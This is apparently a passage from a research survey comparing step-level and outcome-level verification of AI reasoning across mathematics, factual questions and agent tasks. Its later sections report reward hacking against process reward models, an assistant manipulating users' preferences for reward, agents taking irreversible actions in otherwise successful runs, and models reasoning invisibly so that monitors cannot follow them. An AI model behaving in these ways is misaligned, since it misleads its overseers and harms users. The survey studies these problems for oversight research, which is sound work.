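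Models that are better at writing proofs also tend to be better at rejecting invalid proofs for the right reason. Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two abilities on 31 doctoral-level problems. But success at writing proofs had a correlation of −0.49 with accepting valid proofs, and only 0.21 with the combined score. The better provers tended to be stricter judges, so they also rejected more valid proofs, which cancelled much of their advantage.

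### Strict checking of research-level proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared whole-proof prompting with a much more laborious procedure on 21 AI-written proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The proofs answer questions from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research.

The strict procedure splits a proof into small deductions and has an AI agent write out each one in detail. For each deduction, the agent lists what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside and what is trivial background. It must prove or precisely cite every outside result. A deduction that it can't complete stays open. The agent may call a deduction flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must re-examine that objection before rejecting the proof. If five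 rounds in a row bring no progress, it rejects the proof as unverified.

Sun ran each method three times and averaged the results. An invalid proof counted as caught only if the method also identified an offending step.

| Method | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Invalid proofs missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 of 11 (24%) | 2.33 of 10 (23%) |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 3.67 of 11 (33%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
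| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 of 11 (18%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Strict step-by-step agent | 3 of 11 (27%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The strict agent rejected every invalid proof, but it was no better than whole-proof GPT-5.4 at accepting valid ones. The three valid proofs it wrongly rejected involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two of these proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated definition allows these entries to be zero, though experts in the area assume they are positive.

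With so few proofs, these percentages are very uncertain. A method that misses one invalid proof in four would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time, and repeating the runs doesn't add any proofs. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking got 18 of 21 right, the same as the strict agent, so the study can't show that the extra rules improve overall accuracy.

The proofs and expert comments were also public, so the models may have been trained on them or found them online. Sun discarded runs whose logs contained evidence of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got all 21 right when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that it had learned from the published material, but if it hadn't, the result would mean that a well-worded prompt can work as well as the elaborate procedure.

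In larger tests, the wording of the prompt matters. Naik and colleagues compared three prompts on olympiad proofs and found that the one requiring strict step-by-step evaluation made models reject many correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points compared with the other prompts. They also searched for prompts that lead gpt-oss-120B to the actual errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found 108 with the strictest prompt and all but three with a set of twelve prompts that took different approaches. But some of these prompts, used alone, made it reject more than a third of the correct proofs. GPT-5-mini had marked the reference errors with the help of correct solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations by hand.

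### What it costs to check every step

Strict checkers reject many sound proofs partly because a long proof gives them many opportunities to do so. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, and accepts a proof only if every step passes. The chance that it rejects a sound proof of 50 steps is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

To accept 95% of such proofs, it could wrongly reject only about 0.1% of sound steps.

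A verifier's errors on different steps aren't independent, so it rejects fewer sound solutions than it would if they were. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5.7% of the correct steps. The solutions average about nine steps, so with independent errors it would have passed about 59% of the sound solutions, but it passed 86%. Its false alarms must have been concentrated in certain solutions, and many were probably in flawed ones, which also contain correct steps.

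One remedy is to check each step three times and reject it only if at least two of the checks find an error. If the three checks were independent, the checker would reject only about 6% of sound 50-step proofs instead of 64%. But requiring two checks to agree also makes subtle errors harder to catch. If a single check finds an error 40% of the time, the checker would find it only 35% of the time under this rule.

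Kong and colleagues do the opposite with the verifier they trained. They run it eight times on the whole proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs do. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs were independent, only about 19% of valid proofs would have been accepted. The verifier evidently rejects much the same valid proofs each time, so repeated runs reject few additional ones, but a majority vote wouldn't recover many of the rejected proofs either.

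### Checking a proof in blocks

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reorganise a proof before checking it. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier checks one block at a time, assuming the earlier results the block cites are correct. Another call to the model, called the calibrator, then reads all the objections and decides which matter.

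In one example, an early proposition shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treats this as if it showed that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition, but its elements have different signs. The verifier caught this error. In a long proof, the proposition and the lemma may be pages apart, but here the block contains the proposition exactly as it was proved, next to the argument that misuses it.

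The group's most demanding test uses 16 proofs from a later round of First Proof, in which referees had described 24 errors. To get credit for finding an error, a verifier had to locate it and explain what was wrong. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched one of them. Ordinary whole-proof checking found 54%, or about three fewer errors, and 76% of its objections matched.

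On Hard2Verify, the researchers used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and pooled the objections from eight runs. Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Both did worse on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, missing roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

Splitting the work into many small checks doesn't explain the improvement. When the model judged each original step in a separate call, with the full solution in view, it needed six runs to find as many errors as the ordinary method found in one. It did even worse when it saw only the step and the problem. As *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, one false assertion can leave the rest of a proof locally valid, so a step may look correct in isolation even though it depends on an error.

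The rewriting was useful by itself, since whole-proof checking improved when the model also saw the rewritten version. Without the calibrator, every objection to a block counted as an error, and the results were worse than those of ordinary checking. The calibrator may help mainly by dismissing mistaken objections that would otherwise lead the verifier to reject a sound proof.

### Training a grader to find real errors

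Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof grader and found that rewarding correct verdicts left a loophole. Experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader had to list any problems it found and then give its own score. If the expert's score was *s* and the grader's was *s*′, the reward was

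$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A grader that gives a worthless proof 0 earns the full reward even if it has invented the error it describes.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors in a grader's report exist and justify its score. They trained it on reports that experts had rated. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. Score accuracy therefore did not distinguish better reasons from worse ones. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so some of the increase may have come from the grader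 learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than from better reasons.

Kong and colleagues trained their verifier on a similar principle, rewarding it for sound reasons, and compared it with one rewarded only for correct verdicts. Their verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and the two accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs. They tested on only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

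Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs. The grader examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every report of an error. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported error is upheld, it gets a 1. This process replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

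The meta-verifier checks only the errors that the grader reports, so it can't catch one that the grader misses. If every examination of a proof misses the same error, the proof enters the training data as correct. Still, experts judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs for the competition problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks.

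### Formal proof checkers

In a formal language such as Lean, judging the whole proof and checking each step are the same task. The author writes every statement and inference in code, and a small program called the kernel tests each inference against fixed rules. Lean accepts the theorem only if every inference passes. Apart from bugs in the software, it doesn't reject valid inferences or accept invalid ones, so a longer proof is no more likely to get a wrong verdict. It also never fills gaps, so an argument that any mathematician would accept fails until someone supplies the missing details.

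A checker of this kind can also help a model correct its work. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models write machine-checkable proofs about computer programs. The checker caught false claims that the models themselves had accepted. When the models could revise their proofs using its diagnostics, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. The models repaired 125 of the 159 first attempts that reached the required conclusion but contained a step the checker rejected.

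Proofs are hard to translate into formal code. Barkallah and colleagues kept to ordinary language because libraries of formal definitions don't yet cover all of modern research, and because translating a research proof could take experts months or years. Models increasingly write formal proofs themselves. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tests this on 200 graduate-level problems. The best model in its March results, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5%, but that model is now several generations old.

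Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the original one. If a translator replaced the claim that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign with the weaker claim that *S* never contains both *d* and −*d*, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person or a model still has to compare the two statements and the definitions they use.

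## Evidence from outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, a reader often can't judge a step from the text alone. A step in a legal or historical argument may state a fact that the reader has to look up. A step taken by an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a search engine or a command line, is an action, which is neither true nor false. Wrong steps may also affect the final answer less, since a model can misdate a law and still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. Uesato and colleagues warned that their findings on school arithmetic might not carry over to other tasks.

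### Facts and inferences

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an early test of step checking for factual questions. It contains 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total, from three language models that are now long outdated. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged inferences as if all the stated facts were true.

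An answer can state a false fact and still draw a valid inference from it. In one example, an answer says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the inference counts as correct.

Of the answers, 77.3% had at least one step that the evidence did not fully support, and 18.5% had a faulty inference. The first figure overstates the number of false claims. Only 19 of the 40 unsupported steps that the researchers examined were factually wrong, and most of the others needed background knowledge or paragraphs that the search had not found.

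All four general language models in the test were worse at checking inferences than facts. GPT-3, for example, scored 81.4 on facts and 59.4 on inferences (each score averages the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones). The models too often accepted incorrect inferences. A verifier can be good at checking one kind of step and poor at checking another. A smaller model, specially trained to judge whether one text supports another, was the best at checking facts, with 88.4, and the worst at checking inferences, with 47.3.

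Jacovi and colleagues also asked each model whether a whole chain of reasoning justified its answer. The models scored much higher when they checked every step and rejected the chain if any step failed than when they gave a single verdict. PaLM 2's score rose from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9. Four in five chains were flawed, which favours a strict procedure, but rejecting every chain would have scored about 44. Three of the four models scored below that when they gave a single verdict.

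### Fourteen subjects compared

Step-by-step checking loses this advantage when the goal is to pick the right answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four verifiers trained from the same base model. Two, an ORM and a PRM, output scores. The other two were generative. One wrote a check and then a verdict on the answer, and the other wrote a verdict on each step up to the first error.

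The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, psychology, history and engineering. The group trained the verifiers on about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. The final-answer labels came from the answer key, and the step labels came from Llama 3.1 70B. Each verifier then chose among 16 solutions to each of 2,063 new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

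| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | Scoring ORM | Scoring PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The scoring ORM and PRM were never more than a point apart, and the generative ORM beat everything else by at least two points. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the scoring PRM did better than the scoring ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found.

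But the two experiments differed in their labels as well as their subjects. The mathematics verifiers learned from the human step labels in PRM800K. Even the ORMs benefited from these, because a solution counted as correct only if people had accepted every step. In the other subjects, a language model labelled the steps. It had the correct answer and instructions to mark a step as bad if the step contradicted that answer, was hard to verify or did not advance the solution. The PRMs may have lost their lead because their labels were worse, rather than because step labels are less useful in law or history.

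#### Why the PRMs lost their lead

Lee and colleagues blame the length of the solutions, among other things. If a PRM multiplies the scores of *T* steps, the logarithm of the result is a sum, and the errors in the individual terms accumulate. Let σ² be the average variance of the error per step. Suppose that errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and that closer ones have a covariance of at least −ρ. The expected squared error Δ² of the log score then satisfies

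$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ \ge\ (\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T.$$

The paper's bound for ORMs doesn't grow with *T*, but this assumes that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't depend on length. Long solutions could be harder for ORMs too. The measurements partly support the theory. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became much less accurate than the ORMs at judging whether the final answer was right. In best-of-N selection, however, longer solutions were clearly associated with worse results only for the generative PRM. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between its gain over majority voting and the average number of steps was −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the scoring PRM.

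Stricter filtering of the training data appears to explain little of the generative PRM's lower accuracy. The group kept a written check for the generative PRM only if it matched every step label up to the first error, while a check for the generative ORM had to match only the final-answer label. The stricter rule removed many long solutions and left 94,000 training checks, compared with 172,000 for the ORM. However, a looser rule that kept far more checks raised the generative PRM's selection accuracy on the Llama 3.1 8B solutions by only about half a point. Replacing most of the step labels with ones from a Gemini model raised it by about the same amount. The generative ORM remained about five points ahead.

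The paper's remaining argument is the most relevant to step checking. The group tested the mathematics verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions with trace errors, which it called "aha" solutions because a model may notice its mistake and recover. The PRMs did badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. But the group counted rejecting these solutions as a failure because their final answers are right, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted finding the wrong step in them as a success. ProcessBench doesn't record whether a solution later repairs its error, so rejecting some of these solutions may be too strict, but a step checker should reject others.

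The study measured only verdicts on answers and best-of-N selection. It is good evidence for using a generative ORM to choose answers in these subjects, but it can't show which verifier would find the wrong step in a legal argument. One test shows that the ORMs' scores depended partly on the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the steps before the final answer with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' scores on the "aha" solutions fell sharply. However, steps taken from another solution are much easier to notice than one wrong step in an otherwise relevant argument.

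### Checking each step against documents

A verifier can check factual steps more reliably if it has the relevant documents. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), one model answers a question from ten passages one step at a time, and a separate verifier checks each step against the passages before the next one begins. Each step must state a single relation between two things, such as "this film was directed by this person". If the verifier finds an error, it outputs the type of error, an explanation and guidance for the first model on what to do next.

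One question asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The answering model placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a town there called Eden. The model approved this step when it checked its own work. The separate verifier rejected the step, citing another passage that puts Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

The researchers trained the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on about 11,500 examples, many with errors inserted by a larger model. They tested it with five answering models on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the models checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the separate verifier. The gain was smaller with stronger answering models. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on 300 questions, or about ten more correct answers.

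These figures are for final answers, so they don't show how many wrong steps the verifier caught. Some of the gain also came from help with the solution. In a follow-up experiment, the three answering models averaged 75.0% accuracy without checking, 81.4% when the verifier only explained what was wrong, and 85.6% when it only advised on what to do next. Giving advice requires knowing how to solve the problem as well as how to spot an error. The study also didn't include a verifier that judges finished answers, so it doesn't show whether checking during the solution was necessary.

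Kwon and colleagues also found that final-answer labels can be unreliable in this field. Their filtering program flagged between 3% and 14% of the questions in three standard benchmarks as impossible to verify from the passages supplied. The program was sometimes mistaken, but some of the benchmark answers were plainly wrong. One question is about the nationality of a film's director. The passage describes the director as Palestinian, but the answer key gives Lebanon.

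### What counts as a correct action

With actions, the difficulty starts with the definition of a correct step. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for verifiers of agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls action *a*ᵢ correct if

$$P(\text{success}\mid o_{i+1},a_i)\ >\ P(\text{success}\mid o_i),$$

where *o*ᵢ is the screen before the action and *o*ᵢ₊₁ the screen after it. This is the change in prefix value, which in mathematics can favour a repairable error over a sound but difficult method. The objection has less force here, because people usually judge a click by what it achieves. But the probability still depends on which agent continues, and the definition doesn't specify one.

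*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) avoids this dependence by using planning puzzles, where a program can compute the consequences of every move. A move scores 0 if it is illegal, 0.25 if it is legal but makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if it has to be undone, 0.75 if it is useful but inefficient, and 1 if it is optimal. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, for example, a player can legally push a box into a corner and never get it out. Mathematics has no equivalent of such a move, because a valid but useless step never makes the proof impossible to finish. Adding about a million of these graded steps to mathematical training data improved PRMs on mathematics and, especially, on other kinds of reasoning.

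Most real tasks have no program that can grade the steps, so people have to apply written criteria. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a dead link, and −1 if it is wrong, harmful or breaks a rule of the task. In one case, an agent accepts a user's claim without checking it, which gets −1. The task might still succeed if the claim happened to be true, so the same step could count as correct under a definition based on the chance of success. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

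Criteria like these may not transfer well between tasks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with many ways of rewarding individual steps, none of which helped, partly because a plausible criterion for linear algebra was very different from one for logical inference.

### Agents that succeed with wrong steps

Fan and colleagues took 1,000 agent runs on tasks from four existing benchmarks and labelled both the outcome of each run and its steps, 8,509 steps in all. Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

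| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful runs (%) | Wrong steps in failed runs (%) | Correct steps in failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 64.6 | 25.5 |
| GAIA (research on the web) | 12.4 | 62.6 | 27.1 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 3.8 | 31.9 | 64.3 |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with users) | 8.0 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

Success is therefore a fairly good sign that most steps were sound, but failure is much weaker evidence about any particular step. In the software tasks, nearly two thirds of the steps in failed runs were correct. From the published averages, a rule that labels every step correct in successful runs and wrong in failed ones would match roughly 65% of the human labels. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched between 66.9% and 72.1%. This is a small lead over a rule that ignores the content of the steps, although the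 rule has the advantage of using the outcome.

The study tested 20 models as verifiers and found a strong positive correlation between how well they judged whole runs and how well they judged steps. This is the best evidence from outside mathematics that the two skills go together. But as with the proof verifiers in Hard2Verify, some of the correlation may reflect the range from weak models to strong ones. The models also approved steps too readily and often confused harmless exploration with error.

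The correlation doesn't show how verifiers treat a wrong action in a successful run, which is the counterpart of a trace error. This case matters more for agents than for mathematics, because an agent can complete its task and also delete a file or send an email that it can't take back, and a monitor that judged only the result could miss the damage.

*CUARewardBench* was designed to include such cases. Its annotators labelled the outcomes of 272 runs and picked out 346 important actions, including bad ones in successful runs and good ones in failed runs. The best method, which requires a unanimous vote among several verifiers, was right 89.8% of the time when it approved a run and 93.3% of the time when it rejected one. For single actions, the figures were 81.7% and 85.1%. The annotators looked for bad actions that seemed reasonable and good ones that weren't obvious, so judging actions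 may not be harder in general. The figures for actions also combine successful and failed runs, so they don't show how often the method approved a bad action because the task had gone well.

*SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a larger test with verdicts on whole runs and about 5,000 labelled steps, of which only about 500 are errors. A verifier that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time without finding any errors, so the researchers score verifiers on the error steps instead.

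## Consequences for training and oversight

When people can't judge a result directly, they have to judge the reasoning behind it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued this in a 2022 post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One of their examples is a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades. Nobody can wait for the outcome before acting on the forecast, so any trust in it has to come from its evidence and inferences. People already trust some results this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

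Overseers also want to catch systems that reach good results by unacceptable means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect. An agent can still complete its task when any of these occur. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used to review another model's actions, chain of reasoning or both. Such a monitor has to check steps, whether it was trained on labels for steps or for final answers.

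### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun worry mainly that a measure of success can't fully separate what looks good from what is good. A capable enough system trained on such a measure will find ways to score well without doing the job, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. If people judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do, they no longer need the measure. The proposal is stricter than training a PRM. People would break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and supervise those directly. A literature review, for example, becomes a search for candidate papers followed by separate questions about each paper's relevance, design and risk of bias. The argument depends on finding such a breakdown, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem.

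Uesato and colleagues make a more specific argument about systems that tamper with their own feedback. An assistant that deals with the same users many times, and is rewarded for their overall satisfaction, can get more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a nudge may still change what they want later, but the later ratings don't count towards the reward for the nudge, so training doesn't encourage it. A developer could instead keep the outcome reward and penalise tampering, but that only works for tampering that somebody can detect, and a gradual change in users' preferences is hard to detect.

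This protection depends on where the step scores come from. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels scores a step by how often it leads to a good outcome. If manipulating a user raises the final rating, the manipulation gets a high score, and the PRM rewards it much as an outcome-based reward would. The argument therefore supports using labels from people or models that judge the step itself, but not labels that estimate the chance of a good outcome.

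In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried Ought's approach on questions about research papers. Developers split each task into smaller ones, looked for the part that failed and improved it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 53% to 70% at evaluating whether participants kept to a treatment. However, the developers always had the correct answers and used them to find the failures. The experiments therefore show that people can improve a system by inspecting its steps, but not that they can do so when the answers are unknown, which is when the case for process supervision is strongest.

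### The case for supervising outcomes

Final-answer labels take far less work to produce. Uesato and colleagues count one to four tokens of supervision per problem, compared with hundreds for a human-written solution. Rewarding outcomes also allows a system to go beyond what people understand. A developer can reward a chip layout for low power use and small area without knowing how to design one, whereas judging each design decision takes an expert. MuZero, a game-playing system that Stuhlmüller and Byun discuss, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without any human data.

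Reasoning models are now the strongest evidence for outcome supervision. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, learned from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. It received no rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek-R1 also did well on ProcessBench, so a model can become a good step checker when most of its reasoning training uses problems with known answers.

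Advocates of process supervision had partly expected this. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones. Reppert and colleagues predicted that outcome training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless process supervision got better tools. A reader commenting on Ought's post added that people's limited supervision time might be better spent specifying outcomes. That advice is sensible for problems with an answer key or a thorough test, but it helps little with the vaccine forecast.

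Rewarding only right answers may also encourage shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that it favours guessing and testing, because a correct guess earns the same full reward as a derived answer, and a wrong one earns no less than giving up. They suggest penalising the process as well as the outcome, but they haven't tested the explanation or the remedy.

Sound reasoning steps can help even when only the final answer matters. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30% of problems on which the verifier was least confident. Final-answer error fell roughly fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for the model that imitated human solutions and had a PRM choose among its own. The model that was shown five examples and then trained on final answers made more hidden errors, and its final-answer error fell only threefold. The researchers suggest that a verifier's confidence is more accurate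 when the steps are more reliable. They generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

### An imperfect checker under selection

Suppose a verifier passes only 10% of flawed chains of reasoning. That may be good enough if it sees one solution per problem. But if a generator tries 20 independent flawed chains, the probability that at least one passes is

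$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

To keep this probability below 5%, the verifier would have to pass at most about 0.26% of flawed chains. With 1,000 attempts, the limit would be about 0.005%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, which can make a faulty solution less or more likely to pass. If all 20 chains contain the same error and the verifier reliably catches it, none will pass. But a generator that learns from rejections can get a faulty solution accepted more easily than one that guesses at random, and the verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions then doesn't guarantee that the one that passes is correct. Repeated use therefore calls for something like the trustable verifier of Balcan and colleagues, which accepts no faulty solution on most problems.

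A pass also means less on hard problems, because few of the generator's chains are sound. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of sound chains and 10% of flawed ones. If 80% of the generator's chains are sound, fewer than 3% of the accepted chains are flawed. If only 2% are sound, about 84% of the accepted chains are flawed. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge its own solutions to problems it rarely solved, nearly all the solutions it approved had wrong answers.

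### Step scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection, because each update makes highly scored chains more likely. If the verifier overrates some kind of flawed chain, the model tends to produce that kind more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

In a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, a small amount of training on step scores did no visible harm. In one variant, they sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. After reranking, final-answer error was 12.9% and trace error was 3.8%, close to the 12.7% and 3.4% from training against an ORM. But the training ran for at most five rounds, so the model had little opportunity to learn to exploit weaknesses in the PRM.

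More intensive training against a PRM alone has gone badly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, while the share of right answers stayed below 4%. The group attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style. The PRMs failed, since nearly all the solutions they scored highly were wrong. The low accuracy alone doesn't show that the training made the model worse, because a model this small would probably solve few AIME problems under any reward.

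One of these PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had done well on ProcessBench. When its lowest step score was used as the reward, the model learned to write very little, because a nearly empty solution contains little for the PRM to reject. With a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, the model instead learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. A good ProcessBench score did not show that a PRM could withstand such training, because the benchmark's solutions come from models that had not trained against the verifier.

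*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports similar behaviour. When Qwen2.5-7B trained only on the scores of a PRM built from human step labels, it learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM rated highly. The researchers then trained another PRM on labels from their unsupervised PRM instead of human labels. With this PRM, the empty responses disappeared, but the model learned to put the whole solution into a single long step. The PRM then scored only one step, which presumably gave it fewer chances to detect an error.

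Rewards based on prefix value can fail in the same way. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a PRM on 10,000 agent runs to estimate the value of each action, and used its rankings to train the agent. The reward the PRM assigned on validation tasks kept rising, but the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the agent had moved too far from the behaviour the PRM learned from, or that the PRM was trained on too few runs to generalise well.

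#### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without PRMs

The DeepSeek-R1 team tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists their reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define fine-grained steps and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a pipeline for retraining the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a learned helpfulness reward as well, where performance on complex reasoning fell as the reward rose.

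Some of these reasons hold better now than others. Reasoning models can now judge many steps in mathematics, and DeepSeek itself later used learned graders to reward proofs, which have no final answer to match. But defining a correct step is still difficult outside mathematics, as the different definitions for agents' actions show. The experiments with PRM-only rewards support the warning about reward hacking, but a handful of experiments with small models can't establish that it happens "inevitably".

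#### Combining the two signals

One safeguard is to add step scores to the final-answer reward instead of using them alone, so that an empty response loses the final-answer part of the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes two such methods from 2025.

PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which learns to score steps from final-answer labels, and updates it on each new batch of solutions from the model being trained. This helps the PRM keep up as the model changes; a PRM that didn't keep up may have been the problem in the agent experiment. But the PRM's scores still come from predicting outcomes, so it may not penalise a wrong step that seldom affects the answer.

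PURE scores a step by the lowest reward among later steps, while the usual method adds those rewards up. With a sum, errors in the rewards accumulate, and the model can benefit from steps with mistakenly high scores. Twenty mediocre steps at 0.6 total 12 points, while five good steps at 0.95 total only 4.75. With the lowest reward, extra steps can't make up for a bad one. The final-answer reward then counters the incentive to write almost nothing.

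When every sampled solution to a problem fails, final answers can't be used to rank the attempts. In 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used step scores on such problems. The scores helped when they came from the paper's break-and-repair verifier but not when they came from an ordinary process reward model, so the benefit depended on which verifier produced the scores, not just on having them.

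Extra step labels are also more likely to help if they contain information that final answers don't. Yuan and colleagues added Math-Shepherd's step labels to an implicit PRM trained on final answers and saw no improvement. Those labels come from counting right answers, so they added little new information. Human step labels, however, made the break-and-repair verifier better at finding errors. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues measured selection rather than error finding.

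### When the written steps aren't the reasoning

A step checker can't establish that written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a language model's reasoning may happen in its internal activations, and that the written version need not represent it. A model could recall an answer and then write a correct derivation of it, and a verifier would be right to accept every line. Unfaithful reasoning hardly matters in a proof, since a valid argument establishes its conclusion however the model came to write it, but it matters much more when a monitor reads the reasoning to learn what an agent is doing and why.

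Models also depend less on written steps than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a step checker with no steps to check. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

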